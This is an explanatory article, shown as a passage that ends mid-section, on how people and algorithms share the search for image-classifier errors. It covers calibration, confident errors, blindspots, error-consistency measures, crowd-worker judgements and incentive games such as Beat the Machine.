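# How people and models work together to find image-classifier errors

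## What does it mean to discover an image classifier's errors, and why involve people?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "train", or, for a chest X-ray, "enlarged heart" or "normal heart". Developers train one by adjusting a model using many images whose correct labels they already have. Every classifier makes mistakes, and error discovery is the search for them, preferably before they do harm. Researchers have tried many ways of sharing that search between people, who can tell what is in a picture by looking at it, and algorithms, which can sort through far more pictures than people can view.

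### Scores, test sets and averages

For each image, a typical classifier gives every class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. The class with the highest score becomes the predicted label, and that score is the prediction's confidence. In the usual interpretation, given in *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), about 80% of predictions with 80% confidence should be right. A classifier that meets this standard is well calibrated.

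Businesses also rely on a classifier's confidence. *The Science of Rejection* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard arrangement in which software acts on a prediction if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the case is handled as it was before the classifier was introduced, often by a person. In the paper's simplified cost model, if a wrong prediction costs K times as much as handling the case the old way, the best threshold is (K − 1)/(K + 1), or 0.8 when K = 9. The formula assumes that the confidence scores are well calibrated, and nobody checks the predictions that pass the threshold.

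Developers hold back some labelled images as a test set and measure a classifier's accuracy as the share of those images it labels correctly. Because accuracy is an average over the whole test set, a small group of images barely affects it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test images show horses in fog, and the model gets all 20 wrong but 95% of the others right. Its accuracy is 93.1%, compared with 95% if it had done as well on the foggy horses as on the rest. A developer could not tell from this difference of under two points that the model fails on every image of a horse in fog.

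Real cases are less tidy, but the drops in accuracy are just as large. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays, where its accuracy was 0.87. They then had an algorithm sort the X-rays into 15 groups using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, arranged so that similar items lie close together. Accuracy in the worst group was 0.61, because the model labelled nearly every heart in it as enlarged, including 98% of the healthy ones. Sorting patients by recorded facts such as sex, age and race would have missed this, because accuracy in those groups stayed between 0.80 and 0.94. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, found a similar drop in a model that classifies faces by gender, from 92.34%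 overall to 65.91% in the worst combination of demographic traits and picture conditions such as lighting.

Test labels can also be wrong. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had people relabel 31,250 photos from ImageNet, the most widely used benchmark for classifiers. About 38% of the photos showed objects from more than one class, although the original labels named only one, and 4% showed nothing from ImageNet's list of classes. The new labels accept any listed object in the photo. Under them, accuracy rose by 6 to 11 percentage points for five language models that take images as input, while the strongest conventional classifier stayed at 90%. A mismatch with the label is therefore only a possible classifier error, and sometimes a person has to look at the photo to tell whether the classifier or the label is wrong.

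### The airplane at 0.999

*A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are inputs on which the classifier's low confidence signals a likely mistake, while unknown unknowns are inputs it gets wrong with high confidence.

The standard example of the second kind comes from *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021), which tested whether people's descriptions of images help to expose such errors. A model trained only on images of zebras, birds and trains classified a photo of an airplane as "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

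The label was bound to be wrong because "airplane" was not on the list. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a model for cats and dogs has to label a cactus as one or the other. The missing class does not fully explain the model's confidence, since it could have given each of the three classes a score of one third. Presumably it was confident because the photo, with its wings and sky, had far more in common with birds than with zebras or trains. The score compares the listed classes with each other and does not measure whether any of them fits.

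Suppose reviewers have time for 100 images out of 10,000. Uncertainty sampling, which starts with the least confident predictions, finds known unknowns but would miss the airplane, because the classifier is very confident about it. The airplane would also clear the 0.8 threshold from the cost model above. Starting with the most confident predictions hardly helps, because a decent classifier gets most of them right and the reviewers would mainly confirm correct predictions. In the first round of Han and colleagues' experiment, wrong predictions had a mean confidence of 0.785 on classes missing from training and 0.678 on classes the training had covered, so the errors with the deeper cause were harder to catch with uncertainty sampling.

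Confidence is still useful for finding errors. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) showed that it separates right from wrong predictions clearly better than chance, but warned that it is misleading when viewed in isolation. Hekler and colleagues later found that older ImageNet classifiers were overconfident, whereas newer ones such as ConvNeXt are underconfident on images like those in their training data. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models and found that those that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated, even on images from new hospitals or regions. But because calibration is measured over many predictions, even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on one in a hundred of its predictions at 0.99,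 and people can't tell which one from the score alone.

Current systems also have the missing-class problem. Many are vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can match images to text, describe them or answer questions about them. When used as a classifier, such a model picks from a list of names that the user supplies, and the list can lack the right one. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, ran 50,000 ImageNet photos through six of these classifiers twice, once with the full list and once without the photo's true class. With a threshold loose enough to keep 95% of the correct predictions, only about half of the predictions that passed were correct.

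Offering a model the answer "None of the above" does not reliably stop it from choosing a wrong class. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) gave this option to eight recent models, all small enough to run on a single graphics card, and tested them on difficult farm images. When the true class was absent and the other options were plausible, the models still chose a wrong class in 31.8% to 60.2% of questions. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that removing the correct answer from questions about video hardly lowered the confidence of six models.

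### From one wrong image to a systematic error

A single misclassified photo of an airplane isn't enough to tell which kinds of images the model gets wrong. The model might fail on all airplanes, on anything with wings, or on any dark shape against a bright sky. The photo is consistent with all three explanations, and each would need a different fix.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a set of images that share a semantic concept and on which the model performs significantly worse than on the rest. The concept can be an object, an attribute or a relation between objects, as long as a person can recognise and name it. "Systematic error" is the more general name for a blindspot.

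The definition requires both a high error rate and a common theme. A random set of misclassified images has a high error rate but no common theme. A set with a theme can also mislead. Suppose a model is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people. An algorithm that collects the failures will return only the other 10%, and an observer could easily conclude that the model always fails on such photos.

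For this reason Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, keep the group of images that an algorithm returns, a slice, apart from the hypothesis that a person forms on seeing it. A hypothesis is a description in words of a group on which the model supposedly underperforms. To test one they use the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the whole class − accuracy on the described group

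If a model detects 70% of all stop signs but only 33% of those in snow, the gap is 37 points. The hypothesis that the model does worse in snow counts as correct if the gap exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, such as 20 points. A carmaker that wrongly believes such a gap exists might spend a winter collecting snow photos it does not need.

### Five steps, and who takes them

The workflows differ mainly in how they divide five steps between people and machines. With the airplane as the starting point, a complete search could go like this:

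1. Choose images. People can judge only a limited number, the query budget, so an algorithm usually picks which ones they see. In some workflows people go looking themselves.
2. Recognise the mistake. A person sees an airplane under the label "bird". Where correct labels already exist, a program can make the comparison, and researchers often simulate the person in this way. Their term for any source that they assume to give the correct label is an oracle.
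3. Describe what the mistakes share, for instance "airplanes in flight".
4. Find more of the same. An algorithm can retrieve images whose embeddings lie near the known failures, or near the embedding of the description.
5. Verify the description on images that played no part in suggesting it. Johnson and colleagues retrieved candidates by their similarity to the text, checked by eye which ones really matched, and then measured the gap.

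Why people are needed depends on the step. On unlabelled images, the second step requires knowledge from outside the model. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017), say that models cannot detect their own confident errors and conclude that an oracle has to supply the answer. Sayin and colleagues add that people bring broad, tacit knowledge of context that no training set spells out. On labelled images, a program can list every error within seconds, and people are needed instead to describe the errors. This can be hard. In the X-ray study, several of the 15 groups remained partly or wholly "unknown" even with more than 80 recorded facts to draw on, and the worst group was distinguished only by the model's high scores.

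*What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where description works. A model labelled a kitchen as a conference room. People named the objects that should have identified the room, which were the microwave, oven, counter and sink. They also used a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that probably influenced the prediction most, to name what the model had apparently used, a chair and the ceiling. The hope is that dividing the work this way produces complementarity, meaning that people and model together do better than either alone.

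The people in these studies are often crowd workers, who are paid through an online platform to do short tasks that together make up a larger job. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues recruited 300 workers for each of their two tasks and paid them $1.15 each (about $10 an hour). They accepted only workers with an approval rate above 90% on earlier work.

### Scoring a search

Suppose a collection of 1,000 images contains 40 unknown unknowns. A workflow flags 50 images, and 30 of them really are unknown unknowns.

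- Precision is the share of flagged images that are real errors: 30/50 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of real errors that the workflow flagged: 30/40 = 0.75.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.90/1.35 = 0.67.

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. Flagging all 1,000 images would give perfect recall, but a precision of 0.04 and an F1 of 0.08. The number of images people can check also limits recall. If they can check only 20 and nothing extends their findings to other images, recall in this example cannot exceed 0.50, however well they choose the images.

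Uncertainty sampling does badly on confident errors by these measures. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues compared it with random selection for two models, two photo collections and two types of error, and called the results similar. That is slightly harsh, since uncertainty sampling had the higher F1 in seven of the eight comparisons, but its best F1 was 0.33, against 0.28 for the best random result.

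Precision and recall also apply to whole groups. If a model fails on all zebras and a method returns only "zebras with people", precision is perfect because every returned image shows a zebra, but recall is low because the method misses the zebras without people. Someone who trusted the answer would wrongly conclude that the model fails on zebras only when people are present.

Measuring recall, however, requires knowing the full set of errors. Correct labels are enough to identify all the errors on single images, but not all the groups of images on which the model fails, because nobody can check the model on every describable subset of a large photo collection. Researchers therefore often induce errors themselves. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues resampled their training data so that beds appeared only in the class "bedroom", which pushes the model to label other rooms with a bed as bedrooms.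 Researchers know the cause of an error they induced. When an error arises unintentionally, they see only the wrong label and have to interpret why it occurred.

Plumb and colleagues generated artificial images of squares, circles and other shapes, and deliberately mislabeled the training images inside chosen blindspots. The classifier's accuracy was 99% outside the blindspots and near zero inside, so the researchers could count every blindspot that a method found, missed or falsely reported. Natural failures are seldom that stark (the X-ray group stood at 0.61 against 0.87), and a method that finds planted errors may do worse on natural ones. Plumb and colleagues saw the same trends on real photographs, but those experiments were also partly controlled.

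## How do people recognise what an image shows, and do they err where classifiers do?

A person who sees a photo of an airplane under the label "bird" knows at once that the label is wrong. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System*, flashed unfamiliar photos for 20 milliseconds each and asked people whether each one contained an animal. People answered correctly about 94% of the time, and their brain activity began to differ between photos with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds. So checking a broad label takes little effort. Subtler mistakes are harder to catch, and people cannot catch a classifier's mistake if they would make the same one.

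### From a glimpse to a name

Psychologists call the first quick impression of a scene its gist. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the gist leaves out, using 960 image-question pairs with two possible answers each. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right, where guessing would give 50%. With unlimited time they got 75.8% right, and reading the question first raised this by 5.2 points to 81.0%. Reading it first added only 1.8 points for people who had just a glimpse, presumably because they had no time to search the image. A crowd worker who clicks through quickly will therefore notice an airplane among the birds, but may well miss a mistake that depends on a small detail.

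People also use an object's surroundings to recognise it. Palmer (1975), in *The Effects of Contextual Scenes on the Identification of Objects*, showed people a scene such as a kitchen and then briefly flashed a single object. They recognised a loaf of bread more often after seeing the kitchen than after no scene. The same kitchen misled them when the object was a mailbox shaped rather like a loaf. The classifier that labels any room with a bed as a bedroom makes a similar mistake, although a person with time can look at the mailbox again.

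People then name the object. A pigeon can correctly be called a pigeon, a bird or an animal. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, found that people almost always choose the middle name, which they called the basic level. This is the most general level at which members of a category still share a shape and many other features. Chairs, for example, look much more alike than pieces of furniture in general. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that vision-language models also tend to use basic-level names, but less often when a prompt tells them to act as experts.

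Expertise affects how people name and recognise objects. *Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) compared bird experts with dog experts. In their own field, the experts used more specific names and recognised a particular species or breed as quickly as they recognised "bird" or "dog". Outside their field, they named things as everyone else does.

Even people with the same level of expertise differ in what they call an object. In *Object Naming in Language and Vision*, Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda (2020) collected names for one object in each of about 25,000 photos, asking up to 36 people per object. People often gave different names that all fitted.

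A mismatch between a person's word and a classifier's label is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. If a worker types "bird" and the classifier's label is "pigeon", a program that compares the words will report a false disagreement. The problem is worse with ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds and other narrow categories that most people would never name unprompted. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore used data from people who had chosen among 16 broad names, such as "car", "dog" and "chair", and translated the classifiers' 1,000 labels into the same 16. This makes the comparison fair to people, but it also leaves out every mistake within a broad class, such as confusing one dog breed with another.

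### How to tell whether two observers fail on the same images

If a person labels 90 of 100 images correctly and a classifier labels 80 correctly, they will agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Geirhos and his co-authors wanted to discount this kind of agreement when comparing mistakes, so they adapted Cohen's kappa, a measure social scientists use to compare questionnaire answers. They call the adapted measure error consistency.

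The measure records only whether each observer was right or wrong on each image. Observed agreement is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and the mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

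For accuracies of 90% and 80%, the expected agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If the two actually agree on 80% of the images, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A kappa of 0 means the mistakes overlap as much as chance predicts, and 1 means they fall on exactly the same images.

With those accuracies and 80% agreement, the person and the classifier are both right on 75 of 100 images and both wrong on 5. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on only 2. The person is right on the other 15 of the classifier's 20 mistakes. The table shows how these counts change as the overlap in errors varies and the accuracies stay the same.

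| Both wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa | Classifier mistakes on which the person is right | Best possible joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 70% | −0.15 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| 2 of 100 | 74% | 0 | 18 of 20 | 98% |
| 5 of 100 | 80% | 0.23 | 15 of 20 | 95% |
| 10 of 100 | 90% | 0.62 | 10 of 20 | 90% |

The last column shows the result of always choosing the right answer when the person or the classifier gives it. In the bottom row, even this perfect choice does no better than the person working alone, because the person is wrong only where the classifier is wrong too.

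Disagreement is a weaker sign of classifier error when the roles are swapped, so that the classifier is right on 90 images and the person on 80, with kappa still at 0.23. Exactly one of them is right on 20 images, and on 15 of those it is the classifier. If someone flagged all 20 as suspected classifier errors, only a quarter of the flags would be correct, and they would catch only half of the classifier's 10 mistakes. This is roughly the situation wherever a classifier has become more accurate than the people checking it.

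In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for two observers of equal accuracy as the share of images on which one would have to copy the other's result, right or wrong, if they otherwise erred independently. For example, a kappa of 0.3 is what we would expect if one observer copied the other's result on 30% of images.

They also warn against reading too much into a single kappa value. Kappa cannot reach 1 when the two observers' accuracies differ, and it is 0 whenever one observer is perfect. For the same reason, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A low kappa for a very accurate model may therefore mean only that few mistakes remain to compare. The estimates are also noisy, and the 95% confidence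 interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images in simulations by Klein and his co-authors. They recommend at least 1,000 images, hard enough to keep accuracy at around 75%.

### What the comparisons found

On ordinary ImageNet photos, people and the networks of 2020 were both right about 96% of the time when they chose among the 16 broad names. That left few errors to analyse, so Geirhos and colleagues concentrated on altered images. In one set, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each of 1,280 such pictures for 200 milliseconds.

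Kappa averaged 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. The networks' errors were very similar to each other, with a kappa of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, which was modelled on the brain's visual system. AlexNet, from 2012, had a slightly higher kappa with people (0.080) than either ResNet-50 or CORnet-S did.

A difference in accuracy can account for part of such a gap. In an experiment with black silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and the networks 54%. With those averages, kappa could not have exceeded 0.56 even if people had erred only where the networks did. Klein and colleagues later reanalysed a larger comparison of people with 52 models and added the missing confidence intervals. People still shared more errors with one another than with the models, but most of the differences between models were too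 small to distinguish from noise.

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) compared people's errors with classifiers' errors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". They used three sets of labels from crowd workers, which were 81.9% to 82.8% correct. They trained 13 classifiers on such labels for 40,000 pictures, using different methods for handling wrong labels, and tested them on 10,000 others. All 13 were more accurate than the people, at 84.5% to 90.0%.

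They then sampled test pictures so that right and wrong answers were equally common, and counted how often two labellers matched, meaning both were right or both were wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would match on 50% of the pictures. Two classifiers matched on at least 59%, even when they had learned from different people's labels, while a classifier and a set of human labels matched on only 46% to 49%.

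People's mistakes were still somewhat related to classifiers' mistakes. Both did worse on pictures that people had taken a long time to label or disagreed about. A classifier's confidence strongly predicted its own accuracy but only weakly predicted people's, and people were more accurate than the classifiers on the pictures with the lowest classifier confidence. These results come from tiny pictures and from crowd labels that were wrong almost one time in five, so they may understate what careful people can do with full-size photos.

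Kappa also doesn't measure which wrong label each observer chose. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore added a second measure, how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They reanalysed people's and models' answers to photos with 65 kinds and degrees of distortion. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer. Under severe distortion, their mistakes varied more from person to person. Vision-language models made the most human-like errors overall, but no model matched people nearly as closely as people matched each other. The vision-language models tested, such as CLIP and BLIP, are several years old.

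Newer models share more errors with people than ResNet-50 did, but the overlap is still partial. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models trained on very large web datasets, reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45. Kang and his co-authors tested 20 models, including some released in 2026, on the same questions as people. The highest kappa between a model and the majority answer of a group of people was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 81.0% for people in their best condition. Answering a question about an image differs from choosing a class for it, so these figures are only a rough guide to current classifiers.

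In that experiment, each of the 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time. For the stronger models, three quarters of these came from three tests that make up less than a third of all the questions. Those tests often ask about small things in large images, which people may have been unable to make out on the screen. The models' mistakes were spread over many kinds of question, and different models tended to miss different ones. Of 518 questions that people got right, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 strongest models. So a second strong model might catch many of the mistakes that a person would catch in the first.

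People also differ from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared ten people on silhouettes and found an average kappa of 0.489 between them, with pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. It is therefore worth asking several people about the same image. In the CIFAR-10 study, one set of human labels was about 82% correct, while a majority vote among the three sets was 91% correct.

### Can people foresee which images a classifier gets wrong?

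Once a classifier has labelled an image, people only need to know what is in the image to recognise a mistake. To look for mistakes in advance, it would help to know how the classifier is likely to respond. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict this for adversarial images, which researchers compute to make a classifier err. Some are abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as a familiar object, such as a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel".

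In the first of eight experiments, people saw 48 such patterns, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and guessed which label the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. When people had to choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them matched the network more often than chance. The figure was 90% when the researchers simply asked people what the picture was. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify images, including when the machines are wrong.

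Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The 88% figure is the share of people who matched the network on at least 2 of the 48 patterns, a threshold that 45% of blindfolded participants would also have met. The average person matched the network on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% expected by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two versions of the experiment matched it on half of them.

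They also ran new experiments to find out what people based their guesses on. One pattern contained a bright orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano" with over 99% confidence. When the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve, people could hardly tell which label the network had picked. Across ten patterns with such alternatives, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives for the same ten patterns, they chose it 49.8% of the time.

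Both papers' results are compatible with people guessing from visible features such as colour and shape. These features are enough to rule out absurd labels but seldom enough to identify which of several plausible labels the network chose. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes to ordinary photos, designed to mislead networks, can also have some effect on what people perceive.

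Zhou and Firestone observe that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, for example, but nobody takes it for one. A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot express this difference, but a person who thinks about what an airplane shares with a bird could have predicted the classifier's label without mistaking the airplane for a bird.

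People can also look for images that are unusual for their class, on the theory that a classifier has seen few like them. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective*, started from 117,000 photos in 23 classes and had an algorithm pick the 10,000 that looked most promising. Six of the researchers judged 6,000 of these and crowd workers judged the other 4,000. Together, they found 1,925 atypical images, in which the object looked unusual or appeared in an unusual setting.

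Judging this requires some idea of what is usual in the collection, so the workers' screen showed three kinds of comparison images: similar ones, representative ones and random ones from the class. In a separate test with 50 workers per version, those who could see all three kinds were the most precise on average, but each worker judged only six images and the differences were not statistically significant.

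The researchers sorted the reasons for atypicality into 20 types. They applied them to a random sample of 220 atypical images, and a single image could have several:

- In 60%, the object was in an unusual setting, such as a muffin in a glass.
- In 36%, the medium was unusual for the class, for example a drawing where most images are photos.
- In 29%, the setting was more typical of a different class.
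- In another 29%, the object had an unusual shape or some other odd attribute.

Classifiers were less accurate on the atypical images. DenseNet121, a network the researchers had adapted to 13 of the classes, was right on 63.9% of typical images and 42.8% of atypical ones. Accuracy fell by about 19 and 33 percentage points for two other networks. Commercial services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft averaged 27% on typical images and 18% on atypical ones, with five guesses allowed. Some mistakes closely matched people's reasons. A photo of an athlete surfing was labelled "canoe", apparently because of the water.

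Atypicality is a useful sign of error, but a search that relied on it would miss many mistakes. If DenseNet121's error rates held for all 10,000 images, almost three quarters of its mistakes would be on images that people had called typical, because those images are much more common. The network also labels some atypical images correctly. People called a picture of a small helicopter in front of smoke atypical for "firefighter", but the network labelled it correctly because it had learned to use smoke as a cue. Atypicality may also seem more strongly linked to error here than it would elsewhere, because the algorithm that preselected the images used a neural network to identify unusual ones.

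### Why different mistakes need not make a better team

When people and a classifier err on different images, one is often right when the other is wrong. Complementarity also requires someone or something to decide whose answer to use.

In the CIFAR-10 study, one classifier was 85.0% accurate alone, and the human labels paired with it were 81.9% accurate. Choosing the correct label whenever either was right would have raised accuracy to 95.8%. Liu and colleagues instead used a simple rule, taking the human label wherever the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. This gave 90.1% accuracy, less than half of the possible gain. Across all 13 classifiers, adding one set of human labels raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while adding the most helpful other classifier raised it by 1.1 to 2.4 points. The human labels were less accurate but helped more because their mistakes were different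 from the classifiers'. However, the rule can correct only known unknowns, errors made with low confidence, so it would miss the airplane that was labelled a bird with 0.999 confidence.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) combined human and network judgements more carefully in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity*. They added noise to 1,200 photos to make them harder to classify. People and five networks then sorted the photos into 16 classes, and the people also rated their confidence. A statistical model learned how much weight to give each label and confidence level, taking into account which classes people and networks tended to confuse.

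A person paired with a network could do better than two people or two networks, even when the person and the network differed in accuracy. The pair could tolerate a larger difference when their confidence scores were less correlated. A clearly less accurate partner still helps if the correlation is weak, but if it is strong, that partner mostly duplicates the other's information and adds its own mistakes. Collecting people's confidence ratings improved the results further.

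In that experiment, people and networks worked separately, and a formula merged their answers. In practice, a person usually sees the model's answer and makes the final decision, and the results are much less encouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

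When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. One likely reason is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule the AI. In the swapped example above, someone who overruled the 90% classifier whenever exactly one of them was right would fix 5 mistakes and introduce 15.

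The average includes tasks far removed from images, and most of the AI systems are older than today's. It also concerns getting each decision right, whereas a search for errors can succeed even if the person is often wrong. If a developer receives 20 suspected mistakes, someone can check all 20 more carefully, and finding 5 real ones may be worth the effort.

### Who is right when a person and a classifier disagree?

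The more accurate a classifier becomes, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that are really faults in the test labels.

In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined by hand every mistake that a few of the best models made on part of ImageNet. The labels already allowed for several correct answers per photo, and by those labels the best models were about 97% accurate. The reviewers judged nearly half of the supposed mistakes acceptable and about 40% obviously wrong. They collected 68 of the clearest errors as a test for future models.

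The list of cases where the classifier disagreed with the labels contained almost as many false alarms as real mistakes, so a developer relying on the raw list would have chased many errors that did not exist. Removing the false alarms still left a substantial number of mistakes that any attentive person could see.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports a new effort to give accurate and complete labels to ImageNet's whole validation set, the images researchers use to compare models. It argues that earlier relabelling efforts kept a flawed list of classes, some of which overlap. If two classes cover the same things, looking at the photo more carefully won't settle which label is right. Other test sets derived from ImageNet have inherited its wrong labels, and these errors can change which of two closely matched models scores higher.

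Some disputed labels need an expert to judge them. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had ecologists check 13,450 ImageNet photos from 269 classes of wild animals. The ecologists found that 12% of the labels were wrong, and more than 90% in some classes. Most people can see that a photo shows a bird, but telling similar species apart takes knowledge that crowd workers seldom have, and adding more workers does not help if they all lack it. Even with trained annotators, Kisel and colleagues left out most wild-animal classes for this reason, and they relied on expert labels for the weasel family.

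Finding errors in such classes therefore requires an expert to decide what each photo shows. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that names every animal correctly will score only 88%, and a crowd worker who trusts the labels would report the other 12% of its answers as mistakes.

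## What do people find when they search for a classifier's mistakes themselves?

In most of the experiments so far, people judged images that researchers or an algorithm had picked for them. People can also search for mistakes themselves, and researchers have offered them money, points or a place on a leaderboard to do it. What they find depends a good deal on what the reward is for.

### Beat the Machine

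*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), an early and influential experiment of this kind, tested classifiers of web pages rather than images. The two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, were meant to keep advertisements off objectionable pages. A journal article on the method followed in 2015.

Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, which makes missed pages hard to find. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of hate pages and 95% of harmless pages. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. A reviewer would have to check all 20,000 pages to find it and would also come across about 1,000 false alarms. A company can't rely on complaints either, because people usually don't report missed hate pages the way bank customers report fraudulent charges.

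The researchers therefore asked crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that turned out to be a mistake. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, judged what each page really contained. It took four versions to make this work:

1. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours for the judges, so they could not tell whether they were playing well.
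2. In the second, the classifier labelled each page at once and workers got provisional points. They then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because these were much easier to find than missed hate pages. Some cheated by submitting random addresses and insisting every time that the classifier was wrong.
3. The third version split the task by type of mistake. One task accepted only offensive pages that the classifier called harmless, and the other only harmless pages that it called offensive. The system could now immediately reject a page that the classifier had clearly put in the wrong category for the task.
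4. The fourth tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A mistake made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one made with 75% confidence earned less. There was even a small bonus for a page that the classifier got right with only 60% confidence.

For comparison, student interns checked pages from a stratified sample. The researchers divided the range of confidence scores into equal intervals and drew the same number of pages from each. This sample includes more uncertain predictions than a purely random one, so it turns up more errors. For hate speech, 9% of the sampled pages were misclassified, compared with 27% of the pages that workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%.

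Most errors in the sample were near misses, on pages where the classifier had low confidence. But a quarter of the errors that the workers found were pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. Workers found six or seven of these extreme unknown unknowns in every 100 submissions.

These percentages are errors per page, not per hour or per dollar, and finding a page takes longer than judging one. In a talk the same year, *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2011) said that a student intern classified 200 websites an hour for $15, or 7.5 cents per site. At that rate, an error from the stratified sample would cost about 83 cents for hate speech and 47 cents for adult content. An error from the game would cost up to about 80 cents, including the bonus and one judge's time. By this rough estimate, the game was not clearly cheaper per error, and its advantage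 was finding confident mistakes that the sample mostly missed.

Later work on text has measured efficiency more directly. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), crowd workers wrote questions to fool a question-answering model. The paper reports how much time workers needed per successful question, counting only questions that other people had validated. The study also excluded all work from anyone whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time.

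Most of the design lessons from *Beat the Machine* also apply to images. A person looking for misclassified photos needs a quick reply from the classifier, and someone else has to confirm the true label. If missed tumours matter more than false alarms, it makes sense to have people search for the two separately. The measured percentages apply much less well to images. Hate speech is extremely rare, so ordinary sampling does unusually badly at finding errors. Workers can also find web pages by typing words into a search engine, but a photo may have no caption that mentions what makes it difficult.

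### Contradict the Machine

Workers in *Beat the Machine* had to guess where the classifier was weak. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) gave workers a hint. Their algorithm approximates the classifier's confident decisions with short rules about which words a text contains. For example, one rule might be that the classifier confidently labels a film review positive if it contains "best" but not "bad".

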